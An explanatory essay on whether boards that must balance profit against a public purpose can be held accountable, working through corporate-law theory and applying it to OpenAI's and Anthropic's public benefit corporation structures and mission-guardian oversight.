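# Are boards that balance profit and safety accountable for either?

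## What it takes to hold a board to account

Corporate governance is the body of law and custom that determines who runs a company, for whose benefit they run it, and who can remove them. One of its oldest disputes is over how many goals a company should have. Supporters of shareholder primacy hold that directors should run a company for the financial benefit of its shareholders. They argue that managers with several unranked goals can defend almost any decision, so no one can hold them to account. Supporters of stakeholder governance hold that directors should also weigh the interests of employees, customers, the public and others for their own sake. They reply that profit is a less clear and more harmful goal than it looks. The dispute now matters for artificial intelligence because the directors of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, must by law balance investors' financial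 interests against a public purpose. Both companies describe that purpose as developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, and both count safety as part of it.

### What a board does and what its members owe

A company's shareholders elect its board of directors, usually at an annual meeting. The board hires and fires the chief executive, sets long-term plans and oversees the managers who do the daily work. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so the law of that US state governs their boards. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that this law gives directors the general power to make business decisions, though a few major transactions also need the shareholders' consent.

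Because shareholders' money is in other people's hands, the law imposes fiduciary duties, which require someone who controls another's property or affairs to act for that person's benefit. Directors owe two such duties to the company and its shareholders. The duty of loyalty forbids them to use their position for their own gain, for instance by having the company buy something from them on unfair terms. It also forbids them to break the law in pursuit of profit. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide and to read critically what managers give them. The Delaware judge Lori Will, in *Back to Basics* (2026), summarizes these duties as "Be faithful. Be informed." and stresses that the duty of care concerns process, not results.

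Suppose a board spends a billion dollars on a drug that then fails in trials, and a shareholder sues. A Delaware court will start with the business judgment rule, a presumption in the directors' favour. If most of them had no conflicting interest in the decision, and they made it in good faith and with due care, the court will not second-guess it, however badly it turned out. To establish a lack of care, the shareholder must show gross negligence, meaning a drastic departure from what a careful fiduciary would do. Even then, the company's charter may shield directors from paying damages for carelessness, though never for disloyalty. But if most of the directors secretly owned the laboratory that sold the drug, they may lose the presumption and will generally have to prove that the deal was entirely fair to the company.

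Will defends the rule on two grounds. First, every large business decision is risky, and directors who could be sued over each failure would stop taking risks. Second, judges have no training in business and would be judging with hindsight. The defence is strong, but the rule means that courts will punish directors for dishonesty or gross inattention and not for earning too little. If directors are accountable for profit at all, they are mostly accountable to someone other than a judge.

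### The three parts of accountability

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) is about states and international bodies, but its definition of accountability fits a company well. Accountability, in this sense, implies that some people have the right to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether they have met them, and to impose sanctions if they have not. All of this requires information. For a board to be accountable for a goal, someone must be able to observe how it did, there must be a standard to judge the result against, and someone must be able and willing to impose a consequence.

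All three are at work when an ordinary company misses its profit target. Suppose a toolmaker's board tells investors to expect a profit of $100 million, and the company earns $60 million. Anyone can see the shortfall because the company publishes accounts checked by an outside auditor. The forecast is one standard for judging the result, and rivals' profits are another, since they show whether the whole industry had a bad year. The shortfall then has consequences. Some shareholders sell, and the share price falls. The board may dismiss the chief executive. The remaining shareholders may vote out the directors at the next annual meeting, or sell the company to a bidder who will replace them. This is roughly what Keohane means in *The Concept of Accountability* when he observes that markets hold firms and their leaders accountable for performance.

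The arrangement weakens if any one part is missing. Without audited accounts, shareholders could not tell a result of $60 million from one of $100 million. Without a forecast or a comparable rival, they would know the figure but not whether it was good, and the board could present it as a success. The third part can fail even when the other two are in place. If the founders control a majority of the votes and like the directors, the directors will keep their seats even when everyone agrees that the result fell short. The falling share price is then about the only penalty left.

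The test is stricter than the everyday meaning of accountability. Bovens argues in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* that transparency alone is not enough, because publishing information does not oblige anyone in particular to examine it. Consultation is not enough either, because it gathers opinions before a decision and involves no judgement afterwards. A company that posts its safety tests online and invites comments has done something useful, but by this definition it has not yet made its board accountable for safety. Bovens requires only that a sanction be possible. The test for boards also requires that whoever can impose the sanction be willing to do so, because directors have little reason to fear a power that nobody expects to be used.

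The two accounts differ on how to classify vetoes. Grant and Keohane treat a power to block a decision in advance as part of checks and balances, and hold that accountability always works after the fact, so a US president's veto is a check and impeachment is a form of accountability. Bovens counts a veto among the consequences that an overseer can impose. The difference matters for AI because a committee that can stop the release of a dangerous model may prevent a harm that no later dismissal would undo. Sanctions after the fact can help only by deterring people beforehand, which Grant and Keohane acknowledge they may do. But a committee with a veto may itself answer to no one for how it uses that power or for failing to use it.

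Accountability also depends on who is entitled to judge the board. Grant and Keohane describe one model in which the powerful answer to those who entrusted them with power, and another in which they answer to those affected by their actions. Shareholders have the first kind of claim because they entrusted the board with their money. A hospital patient harmed by a faulty AI model entrusted nothing to the developer's board and could make only the second kind. Company law lets shareholders press their claims through votes and lawsuits. The patient has no vote for directors, but may have remedies under other branches of law.

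### Missing rankings and missing measures

At the toolmaker, an old press keeps injuring workers, and safety guards would cost $5 million. A board whose only goal is profit will buy the guards if it expects the injuries to cost the company more than that in lawsuits, lost time and staff who quit. A board with ranked goals puts them in order of priority, or must meet a minimum for one before it pursues another. Its rule might be to keep every plant's rate of serious injuries within a set limit, and then earn what it can. If the toolmaker's plant is over the limit, the board must act, whatever the effect on profit. A board with unranked goals must consider both profit and its workers' safety but has no rule for trading one against the other, so it could defend either buying the guards or not buying them.

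Few real companies have only one goal. Will, who wants Delaware boards to concentrate on shareholders, describes environmental, labour and consumer-protection laws as the boundaries within which a company creates value. This loosely ranks the goals, since a company must obey the law first and can then pursue profit. But legislators set that ranking, and it covers only the matters on which they have legislated.

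Discussions of corporate purpose often confuse two problems a board can have. It may lack a ranking of its goals, so that nobody has said how much of one to give up for another, or it may lack a good measure, so that nobody can tell how well it did at a goal. Suppose the toolmaker publishes audited figures for both profit and injuries, and over three years its board halves the injuries by giving up a third of the profit. This board has good measures but no ranking, so no stated rule can settle whether it struck the right balance. Still, shareholders and workers can at least argue about the trade because they know its size.

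Suppose an AI company's charter explicitly ranks safety above revenue. If experts disagree on how to test whether a model is safe enough, the directors can still release almost anything and claim they put safety first. Having only one goal would not solve this problem. If ten years pass without a pandemic, a charity whose sole purpose is to prevent pandemics cannot easily tell whether it did well or was lucky.

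Will conflates the two problems in saying that clarity of purpose makes corporate performance measurable. Profit is measurable because accountants have spent a very long time working out how to count it, and it would still be measurable if a board had four other goals. A goal that nobody can measure would stay unmeasured even if it were the board's only one. The distinction matters in practice because the two problems have very different remedies. Lawyers can write a ranking of goals into a charter quite quickly if the owners agree to it. Developing a good measure of safety takes research and outside inspection, and in some industries it has taken a long record of accidents.

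### Companies with a duty to balance

OpenAI and Anthropic face both problems because each is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* does not rank the three. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that whatever public benefit a company chooses will probably be much harder to measure than profit. Experts told the reporter that Anthropic's arrangements give it wide leeway in deciding how to measure its public benefit.

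The leading developers are organised in quite different ways. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares three of them and notes that Google DeepMind is part of Google, whose parent, Alphabet, is a traditional for-profit corporation. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. Since October 2025 its business has been a PBC controlled by that nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which held 26% of the shares when the restructuring closed. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model. In July 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company was not yet publicly traded but was considering a debut in 2027. Anthropic is also a PBC, but it is overseen by the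 Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust generally elects a majority of the directors, while the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

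It is disputed whether anyone can enforce a duty to balance. Will warns that a board able to justify any decision by citing competing interests "becomes accountable to no one". Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, observes that Delaware's courts have not yet defined what the balance requires, but that shareholders and the state's attorney general could in principle sue. Anthropic concedes part of Will's objection in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, where it explains that it created its trust because the PBC form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them "directly accountable to other stakeholders".

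The trust and the OpenAI Foundation are meant to supply what the corporate form lacks. Both rely on mission guardians, people investors did not choose who can override investors for the sake of the company's mission. Another possible remedy is to rank the board's goals, which OpenAI has agreed to do for decisions about safety and security. People disagree about whether either will work. Guardians need to see what is happening, but Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, says in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to disclose so little. Guardians must also be willing to act, and Stokel-Walker points out that having a legal right to intervene is different from using it.

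A company's legal form may also matter less than what the people inside it can measure. Revenue appears in the accounts every quarter, and investors react to it within minutes, but safety has no comparable figure. Lévesque contends that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all end up resolving tensions in favour of financial interest, despite their different structures. If that is right, better drafting might help where the cause is a charter that fails to say which goal comes first. It would help much less where directors and staff pursue revenue because they can see their progress towards it.

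## The case that a board with several unranked goals answers for none

Will's warning about boards that can cite competing interests repeats an argument from the Great Depression, long before any state offered companies the PBC form. Economists later made the argument stricter. Its main proponents agree that several unranked goals leave managers unaccountable, but they give different reasons. Some say nobody can enforce the extra goals, while others say nobody can tell how well the board has done.

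### Berle's demand for an enforceable alternative

In 1931 Adolf Berle, a law professor at Columbia, argued that managers hold their powers in trust for shareholders. Merrick Dodd of Harvard answered that the public was coming to expect companies to provide a social service as well as make a profit. In *For Whom Corporate Managers Are Trustees*, Berle (1932) agreed that the men who ran the largest companies worked "more as princes and ministers than as promoters or merchants", and that Dodd's argument was sound as social theory. But he objected that these men accepted no duty to the community, that their lawyers did not advise them of one, and that no mechanism existed to enforce one.

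Berle then considered what would happen if the law relaxed the one duty it imposed on directors, which was to run the company for its shareholders. If a new law let a railway's directors weigh passengers' interests as well, they could tell a shareholder who protested at a lower dividend that they had spent the money on passengers. They could ignore a passenger who protested that the trains were no better, because passengers have no vote and no claim in court. Berle concluded that once the duty to shareholders weakens, managers' control becomes "for all practical purposes absolute", and they will use it to press their own claims on the company's wealth.

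He was thinking of recent events such as the bubble in the Goldman Sachs, Shenandoah and Blue Ridge investment companies, which he blamed on a lawyer and a former lawyer. He also estimated that people who held shares and bonds, directly or through life insurance and savings banks, made up at least half the population together with their families. Many of them relied on that money in sickness and old age.

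Berle argued that lawyers should keep insisting that companies exist for their shareholders' profit, but only until somebody could offer "a clear and reasonably enforceable scheme of responsibilities to someone else". Licht (2004), in *The Maximands of Corporate Governance*, therefore reads Berle's exchange with Dodd as a dispute about means, since Berle too wanted companies to serve the wider community once there was a workable way to make them do it. Berle later wrote that events had gone Dodd's way, but that he was not convinced this was the right outcome.

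Berle was troubled by the lack of enforcement, not the number of goals. If a regulator could fine the railway for unsafe trains and passengers could sue over them, its directors would have two goals and would answer for both. His argument counts against a PBC only to the extent that nobody can enforce its public benefit.

### A manager with two masters

Nearly sixty years later, Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge, and Daniel Fischel, a law professor, put the point more sharply in *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991). In a passage that Licht quotes, they wrote that a manager told to serve both shareholders and the community "has been freed of both and is answerable to neither". They added that this raises agency costs, the losses owners suffer when the people running their property pursue other ends.

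In its strongest form, the argument holds that a board with several unranked goals can avoid accountability even when each group it serves has some power over it. Suppose a chief executive overpays for a rival company because running a larger firm brings prestige. When shareholders complain about the price, the chief executive answers that the purchase saved jobs in the rival's town. Two years later the town complains that its factory has closed, and the chief executive answers that the company owed its shareholders a return. Each answer may be partly true, and neither group can easily show that the other's interests did not require the decision. The economist Oliver Hart made this objection in 1993, when he called a duty to consider everyone "essentially vacuous" because managers could "justify almost any action on the grounds that it benefits some group".

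Victor Brudney, a legal scholar, made a similar complaint in 1997 about directors who had to choose between shareholders and creditors. As a remedy, he proposed that the law give such a board criteria for its decisions and fill its seats with suitably weighted representatives of each group. Licht notes that the demand for criteria is close to Berle's condition.

Easterbrook and Fischel had another reason to keep boards to one goal. They thought the pursuit of profit helps workers and customers "automatically", because a company makes its profits by trading with people who also gain from the trade. Kovvali (2023) quotes them as arguing that society does better to change the prices a company faces, for example by taxing pollution, than to change the company's structure so that it is less apt to maximise wealth. Licht objects that they treat every claim except the shareholders' as fixed in advance,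 when no employment contract or loan agreement can provide for everything that may happen. If he is right, a board will always have some power over people whose contracts do not protect them.

Even so, Easterbrook and Fischel did not object to a company that openly chose another purpose. Rock (2023), in *Easterbrook and Fischel on Corporate Purpose*, recalls their answer when asked what a company's goal should be: "Who cares?" If founders set up a newspaper to publish first and make a profit second, the early investors agreed to that and the later ones paid a price that reflected it. A company could also promise half its profits to its employees, or promise never to move a plant. They objected to surprising investors who had bought into an ordinary profit-seeking firm. By this reasoning, the people who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 have no grievance about its public purpose,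 because they knew they were buying into a PBC.

But the newspaper has ranked its goals, and anyone with the accounts can check whether employees received half the profits. Delaware law, by contrast, requires a PBC's board to balance its goals without ranking them or specifying how much each should receive. Investors in a PBC can therefore knowingly accept the bargain and still have no way to tell whether the board has kept it.

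### Jensen's missing score

The economist Michael Jensen moved the argument from loyalty to measurement. *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (Jensen, 2002), first published in 2001, makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a manager cannot maximise two things at once, and the second is that nobody can hold managers to account without a single score to judge them by.

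The claim that unranked goals leave a board unable to choose is true, except when one option is best on both counts. But a board can maximise a weighted sum of revenue and safety, or set a minimum for safety and then take the plan with the most revenue among those that meet it. Either rule gives a definite answer. The claim therefore shows that a board needs some rule for trading its goals against each other, but not that the rule should be to maximise profit. Jensen relied on a separate argument for that, that two centuries of economics show society is best off when every firm maximises its total value, with an exception for harms to outsiders that no price reflects.

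The claim about judging does not follow from the claim about choosing either. A board might privately apply a precise weighting and choose well by it, but outsiders who did not know the weighting could not tell whether it had chosen well, so the problem of accountability would remain.

Jensen's main target among management tools was the balanced scorecard, which Robert Kaplan and David Norton devised so that companies would judge managers on things like customers and staff training as well as financial results. Jensen called it the managerial equivalent of stakeholder theory and complained that it was a scorecard "that gives no score". It could easily contain two dozen measures, and it had no rule for how much of one to give up for another. Suppose a bank's branch manager improves customer satisfaction and keeps more staff, but misses the targets for sales and costs. The scorecard would record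 all four results accurately, but head office could use it to justify either promoting or dismissing the manager, so the decision may depend on personal relationships.

Jensen's own compromise was "enlightened value maximization". He argued that managers should study how the company affects workers, customers and neighbours, much as in stakeholder theory, but settle every conflict by choosing whatever adds most to the firm's long-run value. That value includes debt and other financial claims on the company as well as its shares, so maximizing it is not quite the same as maximizing the share price. The toolmaker's board would still buy its safety guards only if they paid for themselves over time.

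Jensen also accepted that lower levels of an organisation should generally be scored on something other than value. A factory or a research team can have its own score, as long as it is a single score that fits the company's strategy. So he objects to the scorecard because its measures are unranked, and a company could meet that objection by weighting them. Long-run value, the score he chose for the top of the company, is also somewhat indefinite, because the board can only forecast it when making a decision. Rock observes that boards can usually justify helping other groups as good for shareholders in the long term.

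### Four release plans

Suppose an AI company has four plans for releasing a model, and an overseer has a score for each plan's revenue and safety. The board gives revenue a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and safety a weight of 1 − w. Plan A scores 10 for revenue and 2 for safety, so its total is 10w + 2(1 − w), or 2 + 8w.

| Plan | Revenue | Safety | Total | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 2 + 8w | w is above 4/7 |
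| B | 7 | 6 | 6 + w | w is between 3/7 and 4/7 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 9 − 6w | w is below 3/7 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 5 + w | never |

Plans A and B tie when 2 + 8w equals 6 + w, at w = 4/7, or about 0.57. Plans B and C tie at 3/7, or about 0.43. Plan D always finishes one point behind B because B is better on both counts.

If the board has announced equal weights in advance, the overseer can hold it to plan B, which scores 6.5 against 6 for A and C. If the overseer does not know the weights, only D is clearly wrong. A board that picked A, the least safe plan, could say it puts 60% of the weight on revenue, and one that picked C, the safest, could say 40%. Neither figure sounds extreme, and no evidence in the table counts against either. If the executives' bonuses depend on revenue, they can choose A for that reason and find a weight that justifies it afterwards. The overseer will see exactly what an honest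 board with that weight would have produced.

The example also shows that a board with unranked goals cannot defend every decision, because the overseer can reject D without any ranking. The board can defend any decision that no available alternative beats on every goal. In a company with many goals, that may be nearly every decision, since a plan needs to beat each alternative on only one goal.

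Now suppose the safety scores may be off by 2 points either way. B's true safety might be 4 and D's might be 7. If the scores for A and C are right, D is then the best plan at equal weights, scoring 6.5 to 6 for A and C and 5.5 for B. The overseer can no longer reject any of the plans. Announcing equal weights would not help, because each total is uncertain by a point and all four totals lie within a point of each other.

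If revenue carries less than 3/10 of the weight, the overseer can rule out A, but any of the other three plans might be best. The overseer can be certain which plan is best only when revenue carries more than 8/11 of the weight. Errors about safety then count for too little to change the result, and the best plan is A. So when safety is poorly measured, anyone can fully check the result of an instruction only if it favours revenue heavily enough to select the least safe plan.

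Jensen's remedy gives a board a rule for trading off its goals but no better way to measure safety. A board that maximised long-run value would still have to estimate how much an unsafe release might cost the company, and it could defend either A or C by changing that estimate.

### What directors will do with their freedom

In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2021), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School start from directors' incentives instead of their instructions. They share the worry that companies harm workers, communities and the environment, but they oppose stakeholder governance because they expect it to make these harms harder to prevent.

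Bebchuk and Tallarita argue that conflicts between shareholders and others are common, even after a company has done everything for its workers that also benefits shareholders. A firm that already attracts good staff, and has money left for dividends, can always raise wages by cutting the dividend. Supporters of stakeholder governance give directors no method for deciding how far to go, and generally leave it to their discretion. Colin Mayer, an Oxford professor who defends a wider corporate purpose, replied that leaders often have to make hard choices without clear answers, and that this is no reason to reject the idea. Bebchuk and Tallarita agree, but they raise the difficulty to show that the outcome depends on how directors use their discretion. In their view, a legal duty to weigh other interests would change little, because Mayer and others who propose one would keep the business judgment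 rule, and courts would go on deferring to boards.

Directors have good reasons to use their discretion for shareholders. Only shareholders vote for them. A low share price makes a takeover or an investor campaign to replace them more likely, and directors and chief executives usually receive much of their pay in shares. A director who cuts the dividend to raise wages therefore loses money and risks a board seat, and workers can offer nothing comparable in return. Rock argues similarly about statements of corporate purpose, saying that shareholders keep the power to discipline directors whatever purpose the company announces.

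Bebchuk and Tallarita argue that a promise to balance shareholders' interests with those of others does harm even if directors will serve shareholders anyway, because it helps managers resist the people who can remove them. During the hostile takeovers of the 1980s, concern for workers and communities helped to justify state laws that protected managers against unwanted bidders. A chief executive can use the same concern to persuade large investors not to back a challenger. Shareholders lose some control over the board, and nobody else gains any, because supporters of stakeholder governance do not propose to give workers or customers votes or a right to sue. Managers under less pressure may run the company badly, or sell it to a bidder who will keep them on instead of the one who offers the highest price.

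The promise may also delay regulation. Legislators who expect companies to protect workers and the climate voluntarily will see less need for labour laws and carbon taxes that could force them to. An analysis of directors' incentives cannot settle whether this happens, because it depends on politics. A company's public commitment to safety might equally give legislators a standard to write into law.

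Jensen expected managers without a clear measure of success to serve themselves, while Bebchuk and Tallarita's account of incentives predicts that directors will go on serving shareholders. Both predictions can be right about different decisions. Investors can see dividends and revenue, so they will soon complain if a board sacrifices them for the public. They have more trouble seeing whether the chief executive bought a rival to strengthen the company or to run a bigger one, so managers have more room to serve themselves in such decisions. Both predictions can also be right at different times, if shareholders' power keeps a board focused on profit until years of talk about balance have weakened that power.

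The prediction that profit wins and the prediction that managers enrich themselves cannot both be fully right about the same decision. Shareholders who watch closely enough to make a board maximise profit leave it no room to enrich itself at their expense. If managers can overpay for a company and justify it as being in the public interest, shareholders have less control than the first prediction requires. Bebchuk and Tallarita partly allow for this, since they regard conflicts between directors and shareholders as serious. Under either prediction, the public gains only by coincidence, as when workers keep their jobs because a chief executive dreads the effort of a restructuring.

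The prediction that profit wins applies less well to OpenAI and Anthropic than to an ordinary company, because mission guardians, not outside investors, choose most of their directors. Investors can still sell their shares or refuse to fund the next model, and executives who own shares lose money when the price falls. But directors face a weaker threat of losing their seats, and Bebchuk and Tallarita's argument relies heavily on that threat. Directors therefore have more freedom to pursue either the mission or their own interests.

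### From no single score to no accountability

An obvious problem with Jensen's claim about judging is that people judge one another on several goals every day. A head teacher has to raise exam results, keep pupils safe and stay within a budget. No formula combines the three, but school governors still dismiss head teachers. Voters remove mayors without saying how they weigh crime against taxes. A driving examiner will fail a candidate who parks well but runs a red light.

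These overseers manage without a single score in different ways. The examiner applies minimums, so good parking can't make up for running a red light. The voters weigh the goals themselves after seeing the results. This may be hard on a mayor who had to guess what they wanted, but they still judge the results and impose a consequence. School governors can compare the head teacher with others who have similar pupils and funding. If another school does better on all three goals, they have found the equivalent of plan D.

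An overseer can also learn from repeated decisions. Suppose the AI company's board chooses plan A in the spring and defends it by saying that revenue matters more than safety. In the autumn it faces four plans with the same scores and chooses C. A is best only if w is at least 4/7, and C only if w is at most 3/7, so no single weighting can justify both choices. The board may have a good explanation, such as a new discovery about the model's dangers, but it has to give one. To avoid such questions, a board would have to choose consistently, and its decisions would gradually reveal its unannounced weighting.

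Concluding that a board with several goals is accountable for none therefore requires more premises than proponents usually state. One is that the overseer cannot see the options the board rejected. In the table, the overseer could fault D only by comparing it with B. Shareholders normally learn what a company did but hear little about the plans it turned down, so this premise often holds in practice. A second is that the measures are poor, which is true of AI safety and much less true of the toolmaker's injuries. A third is that nobody has set minimums. A fourth is that managers want something different from what their overseers want, since a board with no such interest of its own could have wide freedom without doing harm.

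The most important premise is that no overseer has both the power and the will to apply its own weighting of the goals. Berle saw this about the public, which had no way to enforce anything. Giving it one is hard. Bebchuk and Tallarita consider letting workers, customers and others elect directors, much as Brudney suggested, and ask how many seats each group would get and how a company's constantly changing customers would vote. Even then, a majority of the board could outvote any one group's representatives.

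If shareholders elect a public benefit corporation's board, they can dismiss directors who gave up too much profit, even without an agreed formula for how much is too much. Easterbrook and Fischel's manager with two masters escapes both only if both are weak. In most companies the shareholders are much the stronger of the two, so a board told to balance profit against a public benefit will usually remain accountable for the profit but may answer to no one for the public benefit.

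## The case for letting boards serve several interests

Few writers who defend a wider corporate purpose deny that it makes directors harder to discipline. Most argue either that the extra freedom does more good than harm or that a profit goal leaves directors almost as free. They also disagree about whom a board should protect. Some would protect only people who put money or work into the company, while others would include anyone it might harm. The difference matters for AI safety because a dangerous model could hurt people who never dealt with its developer.

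### Duties to the people a company affects

In his exchange with Berle, Merrick Dodd (1932) argued in *For Whom Are Corporate Managers Trustees?* that the law encourages business mainly because it serves the community, rather than because it enriches its owners. American railways already had to charge reasonable rates and treat all customers alike. They also needed a public board's permission to issue new shares, and that board put passengers and shippers ahead of shareholders. Dodd expected public opinion to demand similar protection for workers.

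Laws like these could have left directors with the same duty, to seek as much profit as the rules allowed. Dodd thought this left a gap. A shopkeeper can choose to treat staff better than the law requires, but the shareholders of a large company are absent and scattered, and Dodd found it "hardly thinkable" that they would develop a professional spirit of public service. If managers may not act on such a spirit either, nobody in the company can lawfully accept the responsibilities that the public expects of it. Some managers already believed they had these wider responsibilities. Owen Young, an executive at General Electric, described himself as a trustee for its shareholders, its workers, and its customers and the public.

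R. Edward Freeman, a management scholar, developed a similar idea into a general theory in 1984. By "stakeholders" he meant any group or individual that can affect, or is affected by, a company's pursuit of its objectives. This definition is so wide that, for a company developing powerful AI, it could include nearly everyone. Freeman urges managers to look for decisions that serve several of these groups together before concluding that one must lose.

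Dodd himself made much of the case against his position. He conceded that managers might be too close to profit-seeking investors to protect anyone else, and that less scrupulous competitors might make good behaviour impractical. He also feared that asking managers to serve conflicting interests might give them an impossible task and dangerous powers. He explained that his article addressed only whether the law allowed managers to accept social responsibilities voluntarily, not whether the arrangement would work. His answer to the legal question is still disputed. *Changing Corporate Purpose* (2026) argues that the law has always required the modern business corporation to serve shareholders. It traces any different rule to well before the American Civil War, when states granted charters only to companies that promised a public benefit, such as building a turnpike.

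The PBC statute settles Dodd's legal question for OpenAI and Anthropic by requiring their directors to consider more than profit. It does much less to settle Berle's question of how anyone would enforce such a duty. Licht found in 2004 that legal scholars had made very little progress on enforcement since Berle identified the problem.

### A board that no single group controls

In *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law*, Blair and Stout (1999) defend independent boards without expecting directors to be public-spirited. They start from a problem that arises when people must commit to a joint project before knowing how they will divide the gains.

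Suppose two researchers, Ann and Ben, want to develop a drug. Each must give up $3 million of other work to acquire knowledge that is useful only for this drug. If both do so, the drug will earn $10 million, a gain of $4 million over what they gave up. Neither can succeed alone, and nobody can tell how much of the result is due to each. They have several ways to divide the money:

- They could agree on equal shares in advance. Each would then bear only half the cost of their own laziness, and in a team of a hundred each would bear a hundredth.
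- They could wait until the drug is finished. They would then waste time and money fighting over the proceeds.
- They could make Ann the owner. Once Ben had acquired his special knowledge, he could not sell it to anyone else, so Ann could pay him little more than he would earn in an ordinary job. Ben can foresee this and may refuse to commit himself.
- They could hand control to an outsider who receives a modest fee, divides the proceeds and can dismiss either of them. The outsider gains nothing by cheating Ben for Ann's benefit, so both can commit themselves more safely.

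Blair and Stout, drawing on a model by the economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales, see a public company's board as that outsider. When a team forms a company, its members give the company control of their joint assets. Managers settle most disputes, but the board has the final say. Directors rarely need to divide the proceeds themselves, because executives and others know that the board could do so and are less likely to take too much.

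A board like this may be lazy or careless, and Blair and Stout accept that it makes agency costs worse. But they argue that the team may still come out ahead. If the board wastes half of the $4 million gain, $8 million remains, so Ann and Ben can take $4 million each, $1 million more than each gave up. If they had trusted no one to divide the money, they would have gained nothing.

Some evidence suggests that freeing directors from shareholders need not ruin a business. In parts of Europe, especially Denmark, charitable foundations own many ordinary companies. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, report that these companies generally perform about as well financially as comparable ones, often with somewhat less risk. They describe the evidence as mixed but fairly positive. It concerns whether independent boards can run a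 company competently, and does not directly address whether they divide its gains as Blair and Stout suppose. Gubler, in *Testing the Normative Desirability of the Mediating Hierarch*, outlines an empirical test of whether such a board is a desirable solution to the team's problem.

The theory is less helpful to people outside the team. Directors have a reason to treat team members tolerably because they would lose their own positions if the team fell apart. Blair and Stout concede that this constraint is loose and that political power may determine who gets the larger shares. The constraint protects people roughly in proportion to the damage they could do by leaving. A leading AI researcher can threaten to join a rival. A hospital that has built its software around one company's model can leave only at great expense, and a patient harmed by the model has nothing to withdraw. Blair and Stout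 would count a town as part of the team if it had built roads or schools for the company, but their argument does not extend to bystanders who have invested nothing.

Blair and Stout's argument also fits the AI companies awkwardly. They had in mind public companies in which no group controls the board, and contrasted them with private firms run by a few dominant owners. At OpenAI and Anthropic, mission guardians choose most or all of the directors.

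### How many goals shareholders have

Another defence is that even a board that serves only its shareholders has to decide which of them to please, because shareholders differ in how long they will hold their shares, what else they own and what they value.

Some shareholders plan to sell next month, and others are saving for a retirement thirty years away. They would mostly want the same decisions if the share price reflected everything relevant to the company's future, because long-term damage would lower the price today. They disagree when investors cannot see the damage. For example, an AI company that skips six months of safety tests will report revenue sooner, and outsiders may not notice any harm.

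*On the Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, a published reply to Bebchuk and Tallarita, makes a practical version of this complaint. It argues that business leaders have had to focus so heavily on share prices and quarterly earnings that they neglect the health of their businesses and of society. It admits that a more inclusive model would not solve all these problems, but maintains that "doing nothing" should not be an option. This only partly answers Bebchuk and Tallarita, who favour new laws, not inaction. A wider purpose also does not remove the pressure for quarterly earnings if impatient shareholders still elect the board.

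Diversification divides shareholders even when they agree about the future. Suppose an AI company can gain $2 billion in value by rushing out a model, but its two main rivals will lose $2.5 billion between them. An investor who owns shares only in that company will favour the release. A fund that owns 5% of all three will oppose the release because it will lose $25 million overall. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) points out that managers who try to maximise the combined value of several firms may avoid some coordination failures, but may also exploit a joint monopoly. The paper adds that shareholders can have other stakes in a company's decisions. A General Motors shareholder who buys its cars may want lower prices, and one who works there may want higher wages.

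The law does little to settle such disagreements. When Turing Pharmaceuticals raised the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold, its chief executive, Martin Shkreli, claimed that Delaware law obliged him to maximise shareholders' returns. Hart and Zingales think he was wrong, because he could have refused on the grounds that the increase would harm the company's reputation, and the business judgment rule would have protected him. If courts would accept either decision, the duty to maximise value gives directors little guidance on what to charge.

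Defenders of shareholder primacy can answer that profit still measures a board's performance, even if imprecisely. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann, whom Hart and Zingales cite, has argued that shareholders' strong common interest in profit makes it easier for them to share control. They can also compare a company's returns with those of its rivals and vote directors out. And if long-run profit is a vague goal, adding a public benefit gives the board a second vague goal. The disagreements among shareholders show that advocates of a single goal have overstated its clarity, but they do not show how anyone would judge a board with several goals.

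### Shareholders who care about more than money

In 1993, Oliver Hart dismissed the duty to consider everyone, and in his later proposal with Luigi Zingales he still wants directors to serve shareholders alone. But Hart and Zingales object to the assumption that shareholders want only money. Someone who pays extra for an electric car to reduce pollution might also accept a lower return from a company so that it pollutes less.

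In a 1970 article, the economist Milton Friedman argued that companies should make money and leave ethical causes to individuals and governments. Hart and Zingales agree with him about charity, because a shareholder can donate a dividend as easily as the company can donate its profits. They disagree when a company can't make the profit without doing the damage. If Walmart's shareholders worry about mass shootings, donating the profits from high-capacity magazines to gun control may achieve less than not selling the magazines. Similarly, an AI company's shareholders could not use their dividends to take back a dangerous model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

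In one of their examples, a company can earn $150 while causing $60 of pollution, or earn $100 cleanly. The clean option is better for society as a whole, by $100 to $90. Let λ be the weight that a shareholder gives to a dollar of harm to others, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means treating it like a dollar of the company's profit. The shareholder will vote for the clean option if 100 > 150 − 60λ, which means λ must be above 5/6. A shareholder with a λ of 1/2 would value the polluting option at $120 and vote for it. So a board that faithfully serves its shareholders will choose the clean option only if they are quite conscientious.

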